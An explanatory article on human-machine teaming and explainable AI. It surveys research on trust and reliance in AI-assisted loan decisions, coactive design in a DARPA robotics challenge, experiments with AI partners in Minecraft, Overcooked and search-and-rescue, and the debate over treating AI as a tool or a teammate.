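# Human-machine teaming and explainable AI: how explanations and counterfactuals are meant to support joint decisions

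## How a person and a machine share a decision

Human-machine teaming is the practice of designing an AI system as a partner in a shared task rather than a tool that a person operates. A human-machine team consists of one or more people and an AI system whose actions on the task depend on each other. Explainable AI is a related field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. The two fields are linked by the hope that someone who can see the reasons behind a machine's advice will know better when to follow it and when to overrule it.

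The word "team" covers very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 54 experiments that used the label. In one, a person and a face-recognition system decided who could enter a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI flew a mission to take reconnaissance photographs. Most of the experiments paired one person with one AI, and in 18 of them the person accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. This is an AI-assisted decision, in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the final choice.

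In a bank loan decision, the roles are easy to tell apart. The loan officer is the decision-maker, who receives the advice and decides, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that these people want different things from an explanation. The officer wants to decide well, while the applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score. The lender may fear that an applicant who learns this will game the system. A white paper from the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE notes that an opaque score hurts both sides, because the applicant cannot contest it and the lender cannot tell when it is wrong and should be overridden.

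Tomsett and colleagues note that at many lenders, senior staff set the rules and the employee at the counter only passes on the result. The officer in the example below does have discretion.

### One application, step by step

Suppose an applicant asks to borrow 20,000 over five years, earns 2,400 a month, has a co-applicant with a small income, and missed several payments on an earlier loan (all the figures are made up). The loan officer reads the form and talks to the applicant, who tells her that he missed the payments during a long stay in hospital. The model has only the form. Such differences in information give a pair its chance of doing better than either member alone. Experiments often remove them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), for example, 288 people judged loan requests from the same eleven facts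 that the model used.

Next, the AI gives the application a score of 38 out of 100, below the 50 required for approval, and recommends refusal. This advice may be wrong, and the officer cannot tell whether it is. Cau and Spano's model was right in about 83 per cent of the cases they had held back for testing. The officer can use such a figure to judge how often the model errs, but not whether it is wrong about this applicant.

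Explanations are meant to help a person and a machine make a decision together. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, names three kinds of explanation as the most common in decision support.

A *feature attribution* shows how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, the method that Cau and Spano used, divides the gap between the model's average score and this applicant's score among the inputs. If the average is 70 and the applicant scored 38, the 32-point gap might break down into minus 20 for the missed payments, minus 13 for the size of the loan, minus 5 for income and plus 6 for the co-applicant's earnings. The officer sees these numbers as bars of different lengths.

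An *example-based* explanation shows similar cases. The officer might see three past applications, two with a recommendation to refuse and one, for a loan of 12,000, with a recommendation to approve. What the officer can learn from the examples depends heavily on how they are labelled. Cau and Spano showed the model's prediction for each similar case, which is information about the model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a tool in IBM's AI Explainability 360 software that picks out past customers with similar profiles and repayment records, which is also information about borrowers.

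A *counterfactual* explanation states what would have to change for the AI to give a different output. If the applicant had asked for 13,000 and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have recommended approval. A clean payment record would have had the same effect. One refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and Cau and Spano showed three at a time. Finding them and choosing among them is a separate technical problem. It is also easy to read too much into a counterfactual, which describes how the model behaves and is not evidence that this applicant would repay 13,000.

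The officer weighs the advice and the explanation against what she knows. The attribution helps her by showing that the recommendation relies on the missed payments, which she has a reason to discount. But checking the advice this way takes time and effort, and she may skip it. She may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, notes that people cannot absorb long explanations when their workload is high, so explanations belong either before a decision that leaves time for thought or in a review afterwards. A loan officer has time to consider an explanation before deciding, unlike a pilot in an emergency.

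If the loan officer approves the loan, the bank finds out over the next five years whether the applicant repays. If she refuses it, nobody at the bank finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Her experience therefore teaches her something about the model's recommendations to approve, but very little about its recommendations to refuse. A refused applicant has to work out what to change before applying again.

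### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer with a human adviser. The customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

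Researchers measure trust and reliance differently. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) covers 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust by survey or questionnaire, with items such as "I think I can trust the AI". Experimenters measure reliance by counting how often people follow the AI's advice. Questionnaire answers and behaviour agree only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

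A person can rely on a machine too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the usual definitions of both errors.

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | appropriate reliance | under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | over-reliance | appropriate reliance |

When the AI recommends refusing a loan, an officer who agrees over-relies on it if the applicant would have repaid, and an officer who lends anyway under-relies on it if the applicant would have defaulted. Older research on automation calls these errors misuse and disuse. Both can occur in the same task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, the people missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7 per cent.

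An overall score that adds up the two appropriate cells, right advice followed and wrong advice rejected, can rise even when people get no better at spotting errors. If the model is right in 83 cases out of 100, an officer who accepts every recommendation without opening the file relies appropriately in all 83. More generally, let *a* be the share of advice that is right, and suppose that an explanation makes people follow all advice, right or wrong, more often by the same amount *d*. They gain *a* × *d* on the right advice and lose (1 − *a*) × *d* on the wrong advice. The score changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d*, which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

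*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combined several types of input. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down by type of input. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

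There is a further difficulty, which is that agreement need not be reliance at all. If the officer would have refused the loan anyway, her refusal says nothing about the influence of the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide once alone, then show the advice, then let them revise. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI at first disagree, and calculate two rates:

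- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

It is now standard for experiments to ask participants for a decision before showing them the machine's advice. Raees and Papangelis found this step in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses it with loan applications. The step makes the experiment less like work at a bank, where a loan officer may well see the file and the score together. Committing to an answer first might also change how people treat the advice.

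Schemmer and colleagues measured their two rates in an experiment with 200 people who had to identify fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's advice, while the others also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent without the highlighting and 38.9 per cent with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so trust scores alone would not have shown the difference in AI reliance.

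The phrase "appropriate reliance" has more than one meaning. Schemmer and colleagues use it only for human-AI pairs that outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, a condition known as synergy. The case-by-case meaning in the table above is more common, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance even in this sense.

Standardised effect sizes make it possible to compare such experiments even when they use different scales. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

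In the lending experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, and 70.9 per cent when they also saw a predicted outcome for the loan. The scores had a spread of roughly 24 points, so over-reliance rose by about 0.37 of that spread, a small-to-medium effect. Feature-based explanations barely changed it, at 62.5 per cent.

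### DARPA's promise

The US defence research agency DARPA did much to connect explainable AI with human-machine teaming. It planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The goal, as Gunning and Aha (2019) describe it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, was that users should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, which the article calls partners.

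Gunning and Aha had in mind users in much the same position as the loan officer. One was an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of data, often falsely, and who must choose which items to report. Another was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know which situations it can handle. Eleven research teams built explainable systems for such tasks, and another team worked on the psychology of explanation.

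The programme was based on the expectation that explanations would improve the user's mental model, their picture of how the system works and where it fails. A better mental model would then help the user perform the task and trust the system as much as it deserves. Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could show whether this happens. They planned to compare the same system with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and to include a conventional system that could not produce explanations. They also planned to measure satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust separately, which was wise, since a user can like an explanation without understanding the system, or understand the system without making better decisions.

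## What a machine must do to work as a team member

The loan model needs little coordination with its user because it only recommends a decision on each form. But a robot or drone may share a task with a person for minutes or hours, and the machine and the person have to keep adjusting to what the other does. Engineers worked on this problem long before explainable AI became a field, and at first they treated it as a question of how to divide the work.

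### Lists and levels

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. A designer who follows such a list gives each task to the better performer. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated underwater robots, described a range of ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the simplified scale that grew out of this work:

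| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action in time |
| 7 | The computer acts and then informs the person |
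| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

The loan model works at level 4. Later designers built systems that change level while they run, and then had to work out what to hand over and when.

Johnson and colleagues object that the scale describes only the machine, not its relationship with the person. The ranking is also doubtful, because a computer that lists options may have a great deal of power over the outcome if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn the options. Yet it looks less autonomous than a computer that recommends a single option.

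The scale also treats two meanings of "autonomy" as one. The first is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover lacked because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. A machine can be able to do a whole job and still act only on orders, so a single number cannot describe its autonomy.

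Sheridan and Verplank meant their table to cover a single elementary step in a decision. Other researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines, and Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously they had taken it.

For a designer, the biggest drawback of the levels of automation is that they don't show how a change will affect the rest of the work. Suppose a computer used to wait for a person's request before choosing among several options, and now chooses by itself. It has moved up the scale, but the person no longer sees the options and can no longer stop the computer from choosing. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else.

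### What people do when they work together

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) offers an alternative account based on how people work together. It builds on the linguist Herbert Clark's study of conversation and draws examples from relay races, road traffic and American football coaching. Its two conditions for joint activity are that the parties intend to work together and that what each one does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are therefore working in parallel rather than jointly. By this standard the loan officer and her model are barely a team, since she responds to its advice but it does not respond to her.

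People who work together agree, usually without saying so, to give up some of their own short-term goals, to repair misunderstandings, and to tell the others before they drop out. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact. In one of their examples, Bob does not know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid slipping through gaps in the traffic. If Bob is not sure that she has agreed to lead him, he may conclude that she is lost when she turns into side streets, and leave. Alice may then circle back to look for him.

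The compact works only if the parties can predict and redirect each other and rely on common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Because of common ground, a relay runner can shout "stick" without explaining that the next runner should reach back for the baton. Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is a process in which people keep testing and repairing their shared understanding as the situation changes, so a briefing at the start is not enough.

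The same researchers turned these requirements into ten challenges for machines. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) relates eight of them to three properties: observability, predictability and directability. The other two concern the joint work as a whole.

| What the challenges demand | The challenges |
|---|---|
| Observability | make status and intentions obvious; interpret the signals of others; help direct attention to what matters |
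| Predictability | enter into the compact; model what the others intend and do; act predictably |
| Directability | accept direction; negotiate goals |
| Joint work as a whole | plan collaboratively; keep the cost of coordination down |

Aircraft automation shows what happens when a machine fails to direct people's attention to a problem. When ice on one wing reduces its lift, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. Once the automation reaches its limit, the crew may take over too late and unprepared. Simple alarms do not solve this, because a fixed threshold tends to set them off too early or too late.

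The researchers did not expect machines to enter into a full compact. They thought a machine might at best become a team member in the way a small child or a novice can, which is one reason some critics dislike the word "teammate".

### Seeing, foreseeing and redirecting

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named observability and directability as the two basic requirements. For them, observability included being able to see what the machine will do next. Johnson and colleagues made this a requirement of its own and defined all three so that they apply to both partners:

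- *Observability* means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability* means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- *Directability* means that each partner can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

A robot that Terrence Fong described in a 2001 thesis does all three. It drives itself, but when it cannot tell whether an obstacle is passable, it sends a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The picture lets the person see the obstacle, and the answer changes what the robot does. The person can also count on the robot to ask before it goes on. If no answer comes in time, the robot decides for itself.

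Fong's robot can manage without the person but does better with help, which Johnson and colleagues call soft interdependence. They distinguish this from hard interdependence, where one partner cannot do the job without the other. In their experience, the main difference between good and great teams is how they handle soft interdependence, for example through remarks like "I'm running late" that nobody strictly needs. A designer should provide only as much information as the team needs for the kinds of help it intends to use, because too much can also cause trouble.

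### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used these ideas in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 DARPA competition. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve.

Their method, interdependence analysis, begins by breaking a task into subtasks and listing what each one requires. The designer then rates how well each partner could do the subtask alone: fully, unreliably, only in part, or not at all. Next comes a rating of the help that the other partner could give, which may be impossible, indispensable, or useful for making the work more reliable or faster. From these ratings the designer chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what each partner must be able to see, foresee or redirect. For picking up the hose, the analysis looks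 roughly like this:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the team therefore needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the hose without falling | can do it | cannot help with balance because of the delay | walking software that works without help |
| Recognise the hose | cannot | can do it easily | the operator sees the camera picture and can mark the hose's position for the robot |
| Position the hand | can, but unreliably | can, but unreliably | the operator sees which positions the arm can reach, foresees the next movement and can correct it |
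| Check the grip | cannot | can, with a suitable view | the operator sees the hand from several angles and can order another attempt |

The team also used the table to decide where not to spend effort. With nine months to prepare, they chose not to write software to recognise the hose because the operator would always be more reliable at it.

The team learned most from a failure. They recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. The operator could no longer check the grip, which the robot could not do for itself, and the script kept failing. The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a preview of each movement. The operator could now see what the robot was doing and what it would do next, but when a step went wrong, the only remedy was to abandon the script and write a new one. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat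 or skip a step.

In the competition, the team ran about ten scripts in each of its five hose runs, and half of the scripts finished without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures. Before an arm movement, the interface drew a virtual arm in green if the robot could reach the position and in red if it could not. The operator used this tool for 99 per cent of arm commands and controlled single joints directly for the rest. Without direct joint control, three of the five runs would have failed.

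The team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. That score is weak evidence for the method, since the 26 competing teams differed in their walking software, staff and much else. The script is better evidence because the same team used the same robot throughout, and each missing ability led to a particular kind of failure.

### What an explanation can supply

In the hose task, the operator saw where the arm would go but not why the software had chosen that position, so none of the aids was an explanation of the kind that explainable AI produces. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) separates these two kinds of information. A transparent robot says what it is doing ("I am going to search the kitchen"), while an explaining robot adds the reason ("because nobody has searched it yet").

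Knowing a robot's reason for an action can help its human partner. If the partner has just searched the kitchen, the robot's explanation reveals that it lacks this information, and the two can repair their common ground. A robot that says it rescues children first because they are the most vulnerable also makes its next choice easier to predict. Explanations can also show people where a machine is weak. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), people predicted incomes with help from an AI. Information about the AI's performance improved their results, and explanations that conveyed its strengths and weaknesses brought their trust closer to the level it warranted. The task did not require people and the AI to coordinate their actions, so it tested only part of what a team needs.

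Explanations cannot meet some other needs. The robot with the hose could not check its own grip, so explaining its reasoning would not have shown the operator whether the grip was firm. An explanation also does not give the operator a way to step in. Verhagen proposes, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that disclosure is enough for people to control and direct a system, but that they need explanations to predict, check and contest its behaviour. The step-by-step script suggests that disclosure is not always enough for control, because it disclosed every movement in advance and the operator still could not correct one until the team built the controls for it. Explanations also go from the machine to the person, while joint activity requires the machine to notice what the person is doing as well.

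Explanations also take time to absorb. The National Academies committee defines *display transparency* as a real-time understanding of what the AI is doing, and *explainability* as backward-looking information about the reasons for an action or a recommendation. Display transparency supports situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The committee expects people in fast-moving situations to base their decisions on the display, while explanations improve their mental model for next time.

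The committee reports that some experts think live displays matter more when machines keep learning, because what people learned about the machines in training goes out of date. Others reply that soldiers under pressure have no attention to spare for checking an AI, so they must learn what they need in briefings before a mission and reviews after it.

The evidence for live displays is fairly good. The committee cites a review of 15 studies of automation that found clear benefits, and a 2016 experiment in which people decided whether to accept an agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptance by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding its uncertainty raised correct acceptance by a further 2 per cent and correct rejection by a further 14 per cent. People therefore got better at recognising bad advice, rather than just following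 the agent more often. The committee distinguishes live displays from explanations, but reasoning shown on a live display is a short explanation, so the length of an explanation may matter as much as its timing.

### Building a house in Minecraft

Most research on explanations deals with one output at a time. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026), which extends the theory of team situation awareness to AI agents with open-ended tasks, calls this research "tool-centric and episodic". Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), tested explanations in a task that unfolds over time. A person and an AI partner built a house of 89 parts in the computer game Minecraft. The AI collected materials and crafted some of the parts, but only the person could build. They exchanged materials through a chest and could not chat, but the person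 could always see the AI's view of the game.

The AI chose its actions with small decision trees, charts of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. Paleja and colleagues compared three displays: no explanation, a short phrase giving the AI's current status, and the decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the game stopped and they answered questions about it. The displays did not affect how well they perceived the current situation, since the video already showed it. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand the AI's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its next moves.

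In the second study, 30 people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house alone and then three times with the AI, once with each display. Their solo building times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices. The novices built fastest with the short phrase. They built no faster with the tree than with no explanation, even though the tree had given viewers in the first study the best understanding. The experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display showed more of the AI's reasoning.

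Both novices and experts nevertheless rated the AI as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its tree. The program was the same each time, though participants believed they had played with three different AIs.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations took the experts more time than it saved. This is plausible because the researchers had already used a pilot study with 30 people to tune the AI to be helpful, which left little for an expert to work around. The split between novices and experts needs confirmation because the researchers made it after seeing the data and the groups were small. The people in the first study also only watched, so their better understanding may not carry over to someone who is busy building.

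### Cooking with a learned partner

Participants in the Minecraft study could read the AI's rules but not change them. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, also let participants change the rules, this time in the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and score points for every soup they deliver.

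Before recruiting participants, Paleja and colleagues examined how well existing AI partners collaborate. In one of the game's kitchens, the natural strategy for a person is to pass ingredients across a central counter. When a human player tried this with a publicly available AI, the AI stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing. When the person switched to working separately, as the AI did, the team scored 40. The AI had learned by playing with simulated human-like partners, and the researchers suspect that these partners rarely passed things over the counter.

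A second kitchen rewarded collaboration with more points for soups of mixed ingredients. Paleja and colleagues wrote two simple sets of rules for a pair of simulated cooks and compared them with two AIs that had learned by trial and error:

| Simulated pair in the second kitchen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: share ingredients | 408 |
| Simple rule: each cook works alone | 306 |
| Learned neural network | 295 |
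| Learned decision tree | 171 |

The neural network had trained with partners of varying skill, about a third of whom acted at random. It may have learned to work alone, which is best for a cook who cannot rely on a partner.

In the experiment, 50 people played four rounds in this kitchen and four in another where a barrier forced the two cooks to pass items to each other. Ten people took part in each of five conditions:

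- They could edit the AI's decision tree between rounds.
- The AI retrained itself for five minutes between rounds and then displayed its new tree.
- They could look at the tree, which stayed the same.
- They played with the same fixed tree but never saw it.
- They played with the neural network, which they could not inspect.

People who could only look at the tree scored no better than people who could not see it, but those who could edit it did score better in the kitchen where collaboration was optional. In that kitchen, only the people who could edit the tree and those whose AI retrained itself improved over the four rounds. Nobody improved significantly in the other kitchen. This fits the result with the hose script, where a preview did not help enough until the operator could change the next step. But the trees in this experiment had only two or three possible endings, so people could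 not learn much by looking at them.

The neural network beat every version of the tree in the kitchen with the barrier. In the other kitchen, it beat every version except the editable tree, where the difference was not significant. The network had started with a large advantage, so the experiment does not show that opaque partners are better in general. Editing suited some people more than others. Those who already knew decision trees improved faster, and ratings of the editing screen ranged from good to very poor.

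No group in the second kitchen came close to the 408 points scored by the simple sharing rule. Paleja and colleagues see this as a serious failure of learned partners. The simulated comparison supports this view, because the learned pairs in it also played without people. The human scores are harder to compare with 408, because no participant played with a partner that followed the sharing rule.

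### Rescue robots

Verhagen's dissertation includes two experiments on search and rescue. In the first, which he and his colleagues published in 2022, 72 people worked online with a virtual robot. The robot either stayed silent, disclosed its actions, disclosed and explained them, or adapted its messages to the time pressure and to what was relevant. Each participant did one task that made them depend heavily on the robot and one that made them depend on it little.

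People trusted and understood the robot better when it communicated, and there was no sign that its messages added to their workload. Explanations also made them rely on it more, which is a benefit only if the robot is right. Only the explaining robot gave people better situation awareness than the silent one, and only when the person and the robot depended heavily on each other. Heavy dependence also lowered trust and team performance and increased workload. An explanation that helps when partners depend heavily on each other may therefore do little when they don't, and experiments with a single kind of task won't show the difference.

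The second experiment used a real robot that maps buildings for firefighters. In one version it proposed three destinations, explained them, and drove to the one that the operator picked. In the other, the operator steered with a joystick. Four people tried both versions, with up to 15 minutes for each:

| Median result | Robot proposes and explains | Operator steers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.5 | 3 |
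| Rooms explored | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Victims found | 33% | 75% |

The four people mostly found steering more demanding and liked the robot's suggestions, even though they explored far less of the building with the suggestions. Another 26 people, who only watched videos, instead rated the version that gave explanations as more work for the operator (50 against 39 on a 100-point scale) and harder to use.

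Four people are too few for firm conclusions, and the two versions differed in much more than explanations, since one robot drove itself and the other did not. The comments are more informative. Two of the four said they hardly used the chart explaining the best and worst destinations, and two complained that they could send the robot only to the three places it proposed. An expert who had operated firefighting robots liked the automatic driving but wanted to be able to take over the steering when none of the three suggestions was good enough.

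## Whether AI should be designed as a teammate or as a tool

Verhagen's two versions of the firefighting robot illustrate the old dispute over whether AI should be designed as a tool or a teammate. The version with the joystick was a tool, while the version that proposed destinations was closer to a teammate.

Researchers disagree about whether designers should build AI as a teammate or a tool, and about whether anyone should call a machine a teammate. People often treat these as one question. For example, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025, in print June 2026), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, asks in its title how to make AI and in its abstract how to view it. The questions are separate, because a designer can give a machine the abilities of a teammate and call it software, and a company can give a job title to an ordinary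 text generator.

### The argument for teammates

The argument for teammates has four premises, which are easier to judge with an example. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent called Heath Ledger in a company's finance department. It reads invoices, matches them to orders and drafts memos that recommend approving, rejecting or holding each payment. It can ask for missing documents and schedule payments by itself, but only a human manager can release the money.

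The first premise is that capable systems act with some independence. Heath Ledger does, since it writes to people and schedules payments without waiting for a command, but the loan model hardly does, because it only gives advice.

Another premise of the argument is that the machine's and the person's work depend on each other. Hughes and Habli borrow four degrees of dependence from the psychology of teams. In *pooled* work, the members contribute separately, and in *sequential* work, one must finish before the next can start. In *reciprocal* work, two members go back and forth, and in *intensive* work, everyone works on the problem together. Heath Ledger and its manager mostly work sequentially.

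Few people would dispute the third premise, that interdependent work needs coordination, but how much it needs varies. A shared inbox and a standard memo may be enough for processing invoices, while a robot and an operator who correct each other's movements need much more.

The fourth premise is that teamwork is the best model of coordination we have. The argument depends most on this premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. In its favour, good human teams handle surprises well, and research on them has given designers concrete requirements, such as those of coactive design. But people also coordinate through timetables, traffic lights and standard forms, often with strangers, and a designer can give a tool the previews and controls that the hose operators needed. Teamwork is also not a single model, since Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments they reviewed into five types of team and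 doubt that findings from one type apply to another.

The premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that a machine acting independently on shared work needs ways to coordinate with people but need not resemble a human colleague in other respects.

### Symbiosis and augmentation

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) and the engineer Douglas Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962). On this reading, Licklider wanted a computer that would act as a colleague, adding its own competence to the person's and taking part in decisions, while Engelbart wanted computers to extend what people could do themselves.

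The original texts are less clearly divided between teammate and tool. Licklider expected people to set the goals and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work that prepares a decision, so his partners were not equals. Engelbart described an architect working with a computer that he called a "clerk". Unlike Licklider, he wanted to improve the combination of a person and their tools, language, methods and training, so he counted a better-trained user as progress, just like a better machine.

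### The case for powerful tools

The best-known advocate of tools today is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who wants designers to build "supertools" that people control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that a good design can provide high levels of both, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's scale assumes that more automation means less control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman also warns that designers who model computers on human colleagues may neglect abilities that only computers have, such as searching huge databases or showing thousands of data points at once.

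The camera is an easy case, however, because the photographer is there when it acts and sees the result immediately. Controls help only if the person notices that they are needed. The aircraft crews whose automation silently compensated for ice also had controls but used them too late. Advocates of AI teammates conclude that a machine must sometimes take the initiative. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, Kartik Talamadupula, whose company sells software for mixed workforces of people and AI, says that a robot needs more autonomy to be a true member of a team, but he also wants checks on it.

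Shneiderman could reply that a tool can also sound a warning, so the two sides nearly agree on what to build. Both want a machine that does a lot by itself, shows what it is doing and yields control when a person intervenes. They still disagree about how much it may do without asking, and the right amount depends on the task.

*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes replacing both metaphors with that of a sidekick from popular fiction. A sidekick does some of the work and also helps the hero do the rest, so a designer has to plan for both. The paper gives examples from intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and reports that the metaphor led to design ideas that earlier approaches would have missed, though this is the proposers' view of their own projects. The distinction between doing work and helping with it is still useful for Heath Ledger, which schedules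 payments itself and helps with invoice checks by listing discrepancies.

### Goals and responsibility

A more basic objection is that a machine cannot be a teammate because it has no stake in the team's goal. Hughes and Habli ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI, and whether that goal belongs to the task or to the whole team. Heath Ledger may produce the result its manager wants, but it loses nothing if the suppliers go unpaid.

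Critics also say that machines lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in a forum for human-factors specialists, gives the usual reply that people work in search-and-rescue teams with dogs, which also do not think like people but are not regarded as equipment.

The example of the dogs is a good answer to the demand for a humanlike mind. It does not help much with responsibility, because if a dog searches the wrong building, its handler is responsible. An AI teammate would also need a person to be responsible for its mistakes.

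*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical version of such an arrangement in a factory. An AI that issues maintenance warnings would join the team's meeting, justify its warning and discuss the options. The staff would negotiate which powers to give it, such as whether it may schedule the repair, but a person would make the final decision and be responsible for it. In principle, this separates taking part in the discussion from being responsible for the result, but experiments would have to test whether people maintain that separation.

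### Whose labour it is

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects to calling AI a collaborator because of the people this leaves out. He argues that most software involves the work of toolmakers and users, but AI usually also depends on workers who label its training data, many of them in poor countries. He cites an investigation which found that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling material for ChatGPT's toxicity filters, and that many developed lasting mental health problems. When people say that an AI collaborated with them, he argues, they credit the machine with skills that came from these workers. He prefers the word "tool", and points out that nobody says a carpenter collaborates with a hammer.

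Sarkar concedes that people adopted the metaphor of collaboration with good intentions, as an alternative to predictions that AI would replace workers altogether. He also accepts that a new word will not solve the problems he describes.

Calling AI a tool, as Sarkar proposes, still leaves out the data workers, because on his own account people usually credit only a tool's maker and user. He comes close to a better remedy when he asks anyone who keeps the word "collaborator" to acknowledge the people whose knowledge the system replays. His argument is a good reason to credit and pay those people properly, but it has little bearing on how a machine should coordinate with its user.

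One of his supporting arguments is also dated. He wrote that language models could not connect words with the world because they learned from text alone, though he expected this to change. Many current models also learn from images and sound.

### What the word "teammate" does

In Communications of the ACM, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objects to calling AI a "partner" because the word makes people think of AI as human. He says people have to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas with an AI only the answers matter. Researchers can test whether such words change how people think.

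*What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, June 2026) reports three studies. In the first, a survey of 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week, those who saw their AI as a teammate were more accepting of it. But a survey cannot show which came first, and people may start to see an AI as a teammate because it has been useful.

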